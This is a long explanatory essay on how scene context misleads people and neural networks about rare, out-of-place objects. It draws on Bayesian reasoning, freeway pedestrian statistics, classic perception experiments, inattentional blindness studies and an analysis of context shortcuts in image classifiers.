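# When scene context misleads people and AI models about rare, out-of-place events

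## What a contextual prior is and how it can mislead

Scene context is everything in an image or situation other than the object being recognized: the background, the other objects, the layout and the kind of place. People use it to identify what they see, as do the neural networks that label photographs and help to drive cars. It usually helps, but it can also mislead. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives an example of each with CLIP, a model that matches images to words. CLIP labeled a car "plug" with 46% confidence when the car was cropped out of its surroundings, but "car" with 80% confidence when given the whole photograph. Context had the opposite effect on an apple, which CLIP recognized with 99% confidence when it was cropped but labeled a tennis ball with 89% confidence in the full photograph. The researchers chose both photographs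 and the wrong labels available to CLIP, so these examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

A contextual prior misleads mostly when something appears where it does not belong, such as a person walking across a freeway at night. Freeways exclude pedestrians by design, and a driver can go years without meeting one. Yet more than 1,100 people on foot died on US freeways and interstates in 2024, 15% of all pedestrian deaths in the country, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) in *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026). Wang and Cicchino (2020), in *Fatal pedestrian crashes on interstates and other freeways in the United States*, found that 42% of the pedestrians killed on freeways from 2015 to 2017 were crossing and 18% died in crashes connected with a disabled vehicle. They also found that 48% died on dark, unlit roads, compared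 with 32% of the pedestrians killed on other roads.

A person on a freeway is an *out-of-place object*, one that is rare or unexpected in its scene. Psychologists also call such objects "incongruent". Two kinds of information help determine whether the person is there. The *object evidence* comes from the figure itself, including its shape, texture and leg movement. The *contextual prior* is how likely a pedestrian is given the scene alone. On a freeway, that prior is rightly very low.

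### Combining the scene with the object

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to put the two together. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds from the scene × likelihood ratio from the object

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely this object evidence is with a pedestrian in the lane than without one. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is useless and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

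In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) detect pedestrians this way. They multiply the prior odds that a pedestrian is present by one likelihood ratio from a camera and another from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. To get each ratio, they run a ready-made detector on samples with and without pedestrians and compare how often a given confidence score occurs in each set. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two sensors' errors are independent, given whether a pedestrian is present.

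In an example with invented numbers, the prior odds of a pedestrian in this stretch of lane are 1 to 10,000. The cameras detect an upright, moving shape, which favours a pedestrian 1,000 to 1. The posterior odds are 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%, so even after this strong evidence the shape is probably not a pedestrian.

The car should still brake, even though the probability of a pedestrian is only 9%. Suppose hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. Braking is then the better choice whenever 1,000 times the probability of a pedestrian exceeds the probability of no pedestrian, which happens above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The 9% probability is about 90 times that threshold, and any evidence stronger than 10 to 1 would have been enough to justify braking.

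If the system counts the scene twice, it multiplies the odds by 1 to 10,000 again. The odds drop to 1 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.001%. That is a hundredth of the probability required for braking, so the car drives on. For the car to brake, the object evidence would have to favour a pedestrian by more than 100,000 to 1.

It is easy to count scene context twice. *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) describes an algorithm that first labels the scene, then adjusts each detected object's score by how often that kind of object appears in that kind of scene. This makes sense for partly hidden objects, which provide little visual evidence. But a detector trained on whole images may already give low scores to objects that are rare in a scene, in which case the adjustment would lower their scores again for the same reason.

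### Four faults behind one failure

Someone watching from the roadside can't tell why a car failed to brake. The freeway numbers can be used to distinguish four reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

| Fault | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a pedestrian | Brakes above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% | Brakes |
| Bad decision rule | 1 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% | Drives on |
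| Prior too strong (scene counted twice) | 1 to 100 million | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | Drives on |
| Weak object evidence | 1 to 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.1% | Drives on |
| No category for the event | None | None | None | 0.1% | Drives on |

A bad decision rule can cause a mistake even when the probability is correct. A threshold of 50% suits a program that captions holiday photographs, where one wrong label is about as bad as another, but in a car it would ignore a hazard with a correctly estimated probability of 9%. Weakening the prior would be the wrong fix, because scene context did not cause the mistake. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) considers retraining on a different mix of examples. It proves how much the share of negative examples would have to change for an ordinary learning method to make the right decisions when some errors are worse than others, but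 argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. It is cleaner to leave the probability alone and change the threshold.

A contextual prior can be too strong or wrong for the place. Double counting can make it too strong, and so can a small error in estimating the context. *Contextual Object Detection with a Few Relevant Neighbors* (2017) describes a method that avoids crude double counting by raising a detection's probability when the context makes the object more likely than its base rate and lowering it when the context makes the object less likely. Even so, many confident detections ended up with low probabilities when the context should have been neutral. When an object is rare, a small absolute error in the context-based estimate can greatly change the result. Suppose the base rate is 2% and the detector is 99% sure.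 If the context-based estimate slips from 2% to 0.02%, the final probability for the same object falls from 99% to about 49%.

A prior can also be right on average and wrong at a particular spot. *Land use plays a role in pedestrian freeway fatalities* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that nearly three in five of the people killed crossing California freeways died where there were homes on one side and shops, stations or other non-residential property on the other. Only 13% died where there were homes on both sides. Police in Austin, Texas, named a stretch of Interstate 35 with cheap motels on one side and fast-food restaurants on the other as a persistent hot spot. Deaths don't measure how often people cross, but the prior is probably higher at such places than in open country. If the local prior is 1 to 500, evidence of 1,000 to 1 makes the car brake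 whether it uses the local prior or the average one. With evidence of only 5 to 1, the probability is 0.05% under the average prior and about 1% under the local one, and the car brakes only if it uses the local prior.

**Object evidence that is weak or altered by the context.** *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (Potter, October 2026) reported that Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin stop running at 11 p.m. because, according to Musk, it is difficult to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". A gray animal on gray asphalt gives a camera almost no contrast, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. In the table's version of this fault, the calculation is sound but the sensors provide too little information. More light, another kind of sensor, or a lower speed would help.

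A subtler problem is that the scene can also alter the evidence. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule depends on the scene as well as the object, but the simple version of the formula ignores this. Venkatachalam and colleagues show that this fails in fog, where a detector's confidence score no longer means what it does in clear air. They trained a small network to correct each sensor's likelihood ratio, pulling it toward 1 where conditions make the sensor unreliable. Their "context" is mainly fog and light rather than the kind of place. On driving scenes with artificial fog that cut visibility to 30–75 metres, the correction improved detection by 14% relative to a fusion method that did not adapt.

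A background can mislead a neural network even when nothing obscures the object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on images of objects pasted onto backgrounds that suited them less and less. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst-matched pairings than for the best-matched ones. The study also examined the inner workings of one model, a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and pools the information from them. For some of the wrong answers, many patches still pointed to the right object, but that evidence was lost in the pooling. Most of the loss at the worst-matched pairings, however, came from images where few patches pointed to the right object.

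Cropping can partly distinguish these cases. CLIP recognized the apple once Janouskova and colleagues had cropped out the surroundings, so the apple itself provided strong evidence and the context caused the error. Cropping cannot show whether the context acted as an excessive prior or distorted the evidence during processing. These may not even be separate quantities in a network that computes everything in one pass.

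Bayes' rule distributes probability among a list of possibilities. If a driving system's list contains only vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and clear road, an elephant has no prior, and no amount of evidence can raise its odds. The system will report the closest match on the list, however poor. The elephant is an extreme case of a *rare event*, a situation with few or no examples in the training data or in an observer's experience. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, simulates such events, including a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume. More examples of ordinary pedestrians would not help the system handle an elephant, but a general category such as "large thing in the road" might.

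A real failure can involve more than one of these faults, and outside observers seldom have the internal records needed to tell them apart. Investigators did have such records after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Misses and false reports

A low prior produces *misses*, failures to report something that is there. A high prior produces *false reports* of things that are absent, which AI researchers often call object hallucinations. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found both errors in GPT-5, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Asked about a photograph of an office, GPT-5 found the computer mouse but denied that there was a train, although one was prominent in the picture. Shown a baseball field, it correctly said there was no car but reported a ball that was not there.

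Li and colleagues explain both errors in the same way. When the part of the image that should settle the question is ambiguous, the object evidence supports "yes" and "no" about equally, and the scene determines the answer. The ball case is the reverse of the freeway case. Suppose that photographs of baseball fields with a ball outnumber those without one by 20 to 1, and that a quick search finding nothing favours absence by only 5 to 1, since a ball is small and easy to overlook. The odds are still 4 to 1 that there is a ball, so "yes" is the best guess, but it will be a false report one time in five. Some context errors therefore result from a policy that is right on the whole, and a list of striking mistakes does not prove that a prior is too strong.

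The expectation that fills a gap can also come from outside the visible scene. *EyeQ* (2026) had vision-language models identify a person's surroundings from the faint reflection in the eye. Over 50 trials in a kitchen, one model reported a monitor in 86% of them and a desk in 82%. The researchers class these errors as misnamed objects, meaning that the model gave the wrong name to something in the reflection. Each answer therefore missed a real object and reported an absent one. A prior favouring offices rather than kitchens would fit this pattern, but the cause is uncertain.

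### Ways for a scene to be wrong

"Out of place" covers several different situations. The standard list comes from Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, whose experiments found that most such violations made objects harder to detect at a glance. They named five relations between an object and its setting and illustrated the breach of each with a fire hydrant:

- Support: the hydrant floats in the air.
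- Interposition: a building in the background shows through the hydrant.
- Probability: the hydrant is in a kitchen.
- Position: the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- Size: the hydrant is larger than a building.

Support and Interposition are physical relations. A viewer could in principle notice that something is floating without knowing what it is, although identity matters a little even here, since it is normal for birds and balloons to float. The other three relations are semantic and depend on what the object is. A person in a freeway lane violates Probability if the setting is just the freeway, and Position if the setting also includes an overpass where people walk.

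Biederman and colleagues thought the five relations might be enough to tell a coherent scene from a jumble of objects, and they invited proposals for a sixth. The most frequent suggestion was an upside-down object. They rejected it because turning an object over changes the object's own features but not its relation to the scene. This distinction is useful for sorting detection failures on the road. A detector may miss an overturned truck because it no longer looks like a truck, in which case the problem is the object evidence rather than the contextual prior.

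Later researchers added a relation between objects and the actions people perform with them. For *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato* (2021), Shir, Abudarham and Mudrik made 120 pairs of pictures in which someone uses either a suitable object or an absurd one. In one picture, a man takes a photograph with a porcupine. They argue that an action creates stronger expectations than a place does, because a kitchen might contain many things but very few things can take a photograph.

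How improbable an object is in a scene has to be measured, but experimenters have mostly relied on intuition. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, points out that intuition tends to reflect what is plausible rather than what is probable. One well-known experiment used a sand castle as the object that belongs on a beach, yet most beaches have no sand castle. Similarly, a motorist standing beside a broken-down car on a freeway is easy to explain, but the prior probability of seeing one is still tiny. Greene instead measured how often objects occur, using 48,167 hand-labelled objects in 3,499 scenes.

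The five relations don't cover the absence of an expected object. In a photograph of a baseball field without a ball, everything present is properly supported, properly placed and the right size. This kind of violation leads to false reports of the missing object, whereas an unexpected object leads to misses. A road example is a junction that has lost its stop sign.

For safety, the central question is whether a strong contextual prior causes confident errors on rare events that matter. Measuring average accuracy doesn't answer it, and neither does measuring *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A detector could ignore the lane and report a 0.01% chance of a pedestrian on every stretch of freeway. If pedestrians appear about that often, its calibration is nearly perfect, yet it is confidently wrong whenever a pedestrian is present. Torralba's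 *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency* describes a similar program, designed to save computation. It used a coarse summary of the whole image to predict whether a scene contained people, furniture, vehicles or trees, and where the prior for an object was very low, the search for it "need not be initiated". For each kind of object, the program made high-confidence predictions on at least half of the test scenes, and 95% of those were correct. The other 5% were confident errors, and a system that skips the search has no later step that could catch them.

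## How people use scene context and recover when it is violated

People, like Torralba's program, form a coarse impression of a whole scene, which psychologists call the *gist*, before they have identified much in it. Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long people need to see an unfamiliar scene to grasp it. Depending on the question, viewers were right 75% of the time after glimpses of between 19 and 67 milliseconds (ms), and they were most accurate at about 100 ms. They needed less time to judge an overall property, such as how open the scene was, than to name the kind of place. Wu, Wick and Pomplun (2014), in *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes*, describe an experiment in which people could tell a highway from a forest even when the scene was 70 degrees away from where they were looking. A viewer can therefore have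 a contextual prior before looking directly at the object it concerns.

### How much a fitting scene helps

Irving Biederman's first studies, in the early 1970s, compared intact scenes with scrambled ones. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* (Gong, Xuan and colleagues, 2017) reports that people identified and found objects better in the intact scenes. Palmer (1975), in *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, compared scenes that fit an object with scenes that did not. People saw a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then a brief flash of a single object. They identified about 80% of the objects that belonged in the scene, such as a loaf of bread, but about 40% of those that did not, such as a mailbox. Because they saw the scene first, they could have used it to guess an object they had only half seen. Biederman and colleagues noted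 that Palmer had not designed the experiment to measure an effect on perception itself.

In experiments from 1982, viewers read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 ms with a cue to one position, and said whether the object at that position was the one named. They were slower and less accurate when the object broke any of the five relations except Interposition, and generally did worse still when it broke two or three. A fire hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street impaired their performance as much as a hydrant in a kitchen, even though hydrants belong in streets. The viewers' expectations must therefore have included where things go, as well as what kind of place it was.

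An out-of-place object, such as a hydrant in a kitchen, did not make the ordinary objects in the same picture harder for viewers to detect. Biederman and colleagues concluded that viewers still understood the scene correctly, and that this understanding either interfered with seeing the odd object or did not help.

The setting and the other objects in a scene each affect how well people perceive an object. Boyce, Pollatsek and Rayner (1989), as described in Davenport's *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (2005), varied the two separately and found that a fitting background made an object easier to detect whether or not the other objects belonged there. Davenport (2007) found that people also reported related objects more accurately than unrelated ones, whether or not the objects suited the background.

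### Seeing or guessing

In 1998 Hollingworth and Henderson argued that Biederman and colleagues' 1982 results came from guessing. Someone asked about a sofa after half-seeing a living room may say yes simply because living rooms have sofas. Biederman's team had included trials in which the named object was absent, and viewers made more false reports when the object suited the scene. But the team averaged the false reports from fitting and unfitting scenes before calculating how well viewers could detect objects.

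The usual measure of detection is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(rate of correct reports) − z(rate of false reports)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A viewer who merely says yes more readily raises both rates, which leaves d′ about the same. With invented numbers, averaging has this effect:

| | Object suits the scene | Object does not suit the scene |
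|---|---|---|
| Says yes when the object is there | 68% | 39% |
| Says yes when it is absent | 30% | 10% |
| d′ from each column's own false reports | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| d′ from the average of false reports (20%) | 1.3 | 0.6 |

These viewers detect objects equally well in scenes where the object fits and scenes where it doesn't, but averaging their false reports across the two kinds of scene makes them look more than twice as good when the object fits. Hollingworth and Henderson found the usual advantage for fitting objects when they averaged the false reports this way, but no advantage when they counted them separately for each kind of scene.

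Hollingworth and Henderson then removed the incentive to guess from the scene. Viewers saw a scene briefly and chose which of two objects had been in it, and either both objects suited the scene or neither did. Viewers were no more accurate when the objects suited the scene. Hollingworth and Henderson proposed that people identify objects independently of the setting, and that context affects only what they report afterwards. In terms of Bayes' rule, the scene would change the prior odds but not the evidence from the object itself, so lowering the threshold for reporting an out-of-place object could prevent the misses.

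Davenport points out two weaknesses in the new experiments. When a scene contained an out-of-place object, the question was always about that object, which gave it an advantage over ordinary objects. The same objects and scenes also appeared many times, in both fitting and unfitting combinations, which may have weakened the expectations under study.

Davenport and Potter (2004) avoided both problems. They made 28 color photographs, each with one prominent object pasted into a setting, and showed each for 80 ms followed by a *mask*, a second image that cuts the view short. No object or background appeared twice. Viewers then typed what they had seen. They named objects more accurately in fitting settings, and settings more accurately when the object fitted. Both effects remained when viewers had to report the object and the setting together. One fitting pair was a sand castle on a beach, an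 example Greene later criticized, so the experiment tested the effect of plausibility more than that of measured frequency.

Asking viewers to type an object's name is a better test than asking them a yes-or-no question, because it doesn't suggest an answer. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, consider this enough to rule out biased answers. But a viewer who saw only a vague upright shape on a beach could still use the beach to guess its name.

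Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, tested how accurately people could reproduce the state of an object they had seen briefly in a scene. Viewers adjusted a picture of the same object until it matched what they had seen, for example how far a laptop was open or how full a glass was. These details are hard to guess from the scene, since knowing that it was a kitchen would not help much in judging how full the glass was.

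Markov and Võ's first two experiments, with 20 and 44 people, gave weak results. They suspected that repeating the objects had made them too familiar, so in a third experiment 72 people saw each object only once. This time errors were clearly larger in unfitting scenes. In these data combined with the first part of the second experiment, errors in unfitting scenes were about 9% larger than in a control condition that laid two scenes over each other. Errors in fitting scenes were no smaller than in the control. The effect is real but tiny, since the type of scene accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in errors. An odd object may also disturb people's memory of its details rather than their initial perception of them.

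Viewers' ratings of how well the object fitted the scene predicted their errors somewhat better than the experimenters' categories did. Markov and Võ suggest that the ratings reflect each person's experience of where things belong. However, viewers gave the ratings after reporting the object's state, so someone who saw the object poorly may have rated it a poor fit for that reason.

### Clear objects and blurred ones

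When an object is clearly visible, an unfitting scene often hurts recognition more than a fitting scene helps it. Davenport and Potter's viewers named objects best when there was no background. Lauer and colleagues used scrambled textures as a baseline and found that unfitting scenes lowered naming accuracy, while fitting scenes did not significantly raise it. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that fitting scenes helped and unfitting scenes hurt, so the benefit of a fitting scene seems to depend on the pictures and the baseline.

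The benefit is much easier to find when the object is hard to see, as Bayes' rule predicts. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* (Willems and Peelen, 2021) describes an experiment with objects so degraded that people could not recognize them alone but easily could in a scene. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where activity changes, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when. A degraded object in its scene produced a pattern of activity in visual cortex much like that of a clear object shown alone.

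The scene could have produced part of that pattern by itself, so the researchers also showed the scene and the degraded object separately. A computer identified the object's category from the fMRI patterns better when the object was in the scene than the separate results added together would predict, so the brain was combining the two rather than responding to each separately. Markov and Võ describe a later experiment in which magnetic stimulation of a scene-processing area, and then of an object-processing area, impaired recognition. This supports the idea that scene areas send information back to object areas.

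These results indicate that context changes how the brain processes an object, which is hard to reconcile with Hollingworth and Henderson's view that it affects only the answer people give. Hollingworth and Henderson were right about the flaw in the 1982 calculation, and guessing probably inflated some early effects. Context can help people recognize an object, but it can also mislead them. Willems and Peelen note that people see the same distant shape as a boat on a lake and as a car on a road. If a car were in the lake, the same process would presumably make it look more like a boat.

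### What happens when an object does not fit

People can nevertheless recognize an octopus in a farmyard if they get a proper look at it. The viewer seems to grasp the gist of the scene first and form expectations from it. The object then conflicts with those expectations, the brain processes it for longer, and the viewer settles on an identity that the scene made unlikely. Researchers have measured the gist, the response to the conflict and the extra processing, but they have mostly inferred the change of mind.

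People can notice a conflict between an object and its setting after a single glance. In their second 1982 experiment, Biederman and colleagues asked viewers to report whether anything was wrong with how an object related to its setting. After a 150 ms glance, viewers detected an object in the wrong place or of the wrong size at least as well as one that floated in the air. They did not seem to need to work out the physical layout before the meaning.

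Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, shows roughly when the brain responds to an out-of-place object. About 400 ms after the object appears, the voltage over the middle of the head is more negative than it is for a fitting object. This difference, the *N400*, also appears when a word does not fit its sentence. Many studies find a similar difference, the *N300*, at about 300 ms. One interpretation is that the N300 reflects the effort of matching the object against what the viewer expected from the scene, before identification is complete, while the N400 reflects the effort of fitting its meaning into the scene. But Lauer and colleagues caution that researchers still disagree about whether these are two separate responses. Their own experiment found both when the only context was a close-up of a material, such as bathroom tiles, that the object did not belong with.

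A stronger voltage does not show what the brain is doing with the extra activity. To investigate this, Krugliak, Draschkow and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context*, reanalyzed EEG recordings from 40 people. Each person had seen 152 scenes, half with a fitting object and half with an out-of-place one. The scene appeared first, then a red dot marked a position, and about half a second later the object appeared there and stayed for two seconds.

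The researchers described each object by features that other people had listed for it, such as "has stripes" and "eats grass" for a zebra. They used these features to calculate how similar any two objects were in meaning. They also calculated how similar the EEG patterns for the two objects were at each moment after an object appeared. If objects with similar meanings produce similar patterns at some moment, the brain is probably processing meaning then.

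EEG patterns matched the meaning of out-of-place objects from about 140 to 360 ms and again from about 620 to 765 ms. For objects that fit the scene, the match began at about the same time but ended around 235 ms. In a direct comparison, the match was stronger for out-of-place objects at about 280–395 ms and again at about 600–870 ms. Krugliak and colleagues conclude that the brain starts processing the meaning of both kinds of object at the same time but continues longer when the object does not fit.

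The late difference is better established than the shared start, because the match for fitting objects fell just short of statistical significance and the statistical method does not give exact starting times. An earlier EEG study, which Krugliak and colleagues discuss, compared intact objects with scrambled ones and suggested that an unfitting scene delays identification itself. Delay and prolonged processing could both occur. The participants in the 2023 data only had to spot exact repetitions, so the recordings don't show when anyone identified the octopus or whether they first took it for something else.

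Eye movements show a similar pattern on a slower timescale. When Loftus and Mackworth (1978) showed people drawings that included an octopus in a farmyard, they looked at the octopus for longer than at a tractor, and later studies have repeatedly found the same effect. Loftus and Mackworth also reported that odd objects attract the eyes sooner, but this is less certain. Henderson, Weeks and Hollingworth (1999) failed to find it. Wu and colleagues suggest that some early results came from how experimenters made the pictures, because a pasted object can stand out through its lighting or edges. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the failed replications but think most of the evidence still favors early attraction. This disagreement matters more for safety than how long people look, because if a strange object does not attract the eyes, recovery can't begin until the viewer happens to look at it.

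Looking time is also only an indirect measure of recognition. A fixation, the pause between two eye movements, lasts about 300 ms, which is longer than people need to identify many objects. People may look longer at an object because they are identifying it, fitting it into the scene or memorizing it, or because it interests them. De Graef, Christiaens and d'Ydewalle (1990) removed the need to memorize by having people count meaningless shapes scattered among the real objects. People still looked longer at out-of-place objects, but only after they had looked at several places in the scene.

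Recovery therefore probably depends heavily on viewing time. The classic experiments found large drops in performance when people saw a picture for only 80 or 150 ms, whereas the extra processing in the EEG data appears only after about 280 ms. The brain can continue to process a picture after it disappears, but a mask limits the information available to it. Neither Biederman and colleagues nor Davenport and Potter tested viewing times of a second or two, so their experiments don't show how quickly performance improves with longer viewing. Even a short delay can matter to a driver, because a car at 70 miles per hour travels about nine metres during one 300 ms fixation.

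### Rare targets

More time helps only if people use it, and they tend to give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for a target in cluttered displays somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

Viewers' expectation of how often a target appears comes from earlier displays rather than the current scene, so it is not strictly a contextual prior, but it changes the prior odds in the same way. If prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99. Someone trying to minimize total errors should then require evidence 99 times as strong before reporting a target. This is a poor policy for guns in luggage or pedestrians on a freeway, because missing one is much worse than a false alarm.

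Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, writes that people typically make fewer correct reports and fewer false ones when targets are rare. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence. They also end their searches sooner, so they collect less evidence. A guide from the UK research centre CREST, *detecting rare targets*, adds that observers often look at a rare target and still fail to identify it.

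Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Ten of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They initially missed 27% of the rare tools, but their corrections cut this to 10%. They had seen many of the tools but had already pressed the key for "absent". Even people without the correction key slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them about it.

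Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves, but ten people are too few to establish this. In the group with the correction key, misses rose from 4% for common tools to 10% for rare ones. The increase was not statistically significant, but it may be real. Wolfe's team also found that forcing people to slow down left their miss rates fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalty for answering too fast may have made people start searching later rather than search longer.

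Mitroff later reported much worse results for extremely rare targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so inexperience may explain part of the difference.

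Researchers disagree about how far this applies to professionals. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that low prevalence might cause about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, and puts the overall miss rate at 20–30%. But a 2003 study that Fleck and Mitroff cite found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately image readers detected disease. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image, while people in the tool experiment took less than three seconds per display, so a hurried keypress is unlikely to explain a missed tumor. A radiologist could still miss one by demanding too much evidence before reporting it.

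### Objects that nobody is looking for

People are even worse at noticing objects unrelated to their task than at finding ones they are looking for, such as guns in a baggage scan. This failure to notice unrelated objects is called *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

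Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

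Later studies with weaker methods have found similar results. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an online survey in which only 34 of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees reported a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray. The survey invited comments on the case at the end but did not ask directly about a gorilla, so some people may have seen it and not mentioned it. In another study, 51 chiropractic students viewed 20 X-rays, three of which contained a gorilla. Between 10% and 20% of the students noticed each gorilla, but anyone who spotted the first had reason to look for more.

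These experiments don't show that the gorilla was hard to see because it was out of place in a lung, since none of them compared it with an equally unexpected object that belongs in a chest scan. A study by Williams and colleagues, also in the review, comes closer to making that comparison. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Breast tissue is a normal part of such a scan, yet 66% failed to report the mass, while 30% missed the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule. Concentrating on one task can evidently make people miss an object even when it isn't strange for the scene.

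Hults and colleagues warn that many medical studies don't isolate inattentional blindness. To do so, a study must use an unexpected object, give people a task that doesn't require detecting it, and directly measure whether they noticed it. The breast study didn't meet these conditions because it contained two unexpected findings, and noticing one may have changed how people searched for the other. Whether a miss is due to inattentional blindness makes no difference to the patient, but it affects what would help. Tests of attention and memory barely predict who will notice an unexpected object, so hospitals can't solve the problem by selecting people who score well. Experience may help when it makes the object less unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

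Recovery does not seem to be automatic, since some radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and still missed it, even though an ape in a lung should conflict with every expectation about a chest scan. Brain and eye-movement studies show that people do give out-of-place objects extra processing, but most of these studies used large, clear objects and gave viewers no competing target to find. Under other conditions, an object may never get enough attention for viewers to notice the conflict. Even when they do notice it, recovery can be incomplete. People with a correction key and unlimited time to search still missed one in ten of the rare tools they had been told to find.

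## How deep networks come to rely on context

Training determines how much weight a neural network gives to the scene when it classifies an image. The network usually makes a single pass over the picture, whereas a person who misjudges an out-of-place object can look again.

### What training rewards

In standard training, a network receives a photograph with a label such as "cow" and outputs a probability for each possible label. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce its *loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The label applies to the whole photograph and does not mark which pixels belong to the cow. If grass and horns both tend to appear in photographs labeled "cow", the network can use both to reduce the loss. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network can improve its score with any correlation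 between images and labels that also holds in new examples. The usual test does not discourage this, because the test photographs come from the same collection and show the same kinds of cow on the same kinds of grass.

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish cows from camels, which are equally common. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the scene agrees with the label in 95% of photographs. The classifier also reads the animal's shape, and does so correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the scene fits the animal.

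The best possible classifier combines the two cues by Bayes' rule. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each cue contributes its *log-odds*:

scene: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

If both cues suggest a cow, the log-odds add up to 5.14, or odds of 171 to 1 and a probability of 99.4%. If the scene suggests a cow but the shape suggests a camel, the scene outweighs the shape by about 0.75, or odds of 19 to 9, so the classifier labels the image "cow" with 68% confidence.

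| Scene | Shape | Share of photographs | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the animal | Read correctly | 85.5% | 99.4% | Right |
| Fits the animal | Misread | 9.5% | 68% | Right |
| Misleads | Read correctly | 4.5% | 68% | Wrong |
| Misleads | Misread | 0.5% | 99.4% | Wrong |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated, and its overall accuracy is 95%. It is right 99.4% of the time when the cues agree and 68% of the time when they conflict, which happens in 14% of the photographs. Yet it is wrong about every photograph in which the scene misleads, with an average confidence of 71%.

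A classifier that used only the scene would give the same answers as one that used both cues, because the shape never outweighs the scene and affects only the confidence. Training still favors using both, because confidence affects the standard loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The average loss is 0.33 for a classifier that uses only the shape, 0.20 for one that uses only the scene, and 0.12 for one that uses both. Ignoring the scene would therefore almost triple the loss.

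### Useful context and shortcuts

Relying on the scene makes sense here as long as future photographs resemble the training ones, since shape alone would give only 90% accuracy. The scene becomes a shortcut if someone uses the classifier where grass and sand no longer go with particular animals. In a region where half of the cows stand on sand and half of the camels on grass, the scene gives no information about the animal. The classifier still follows the scene, so it is right only half the time, although shape alone would still give 90%. It is also no longer calibrated, because when the cues conflict it is still 68% confident but right only 10% of the time.

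Context can also be a shortcut when the location stays the same, if the 5% of photographs with misleading scenes include the cases that matter most. Whether the scene is a useful cue or a shortcut therefore depends on where people use the network and which mistakes are serious.

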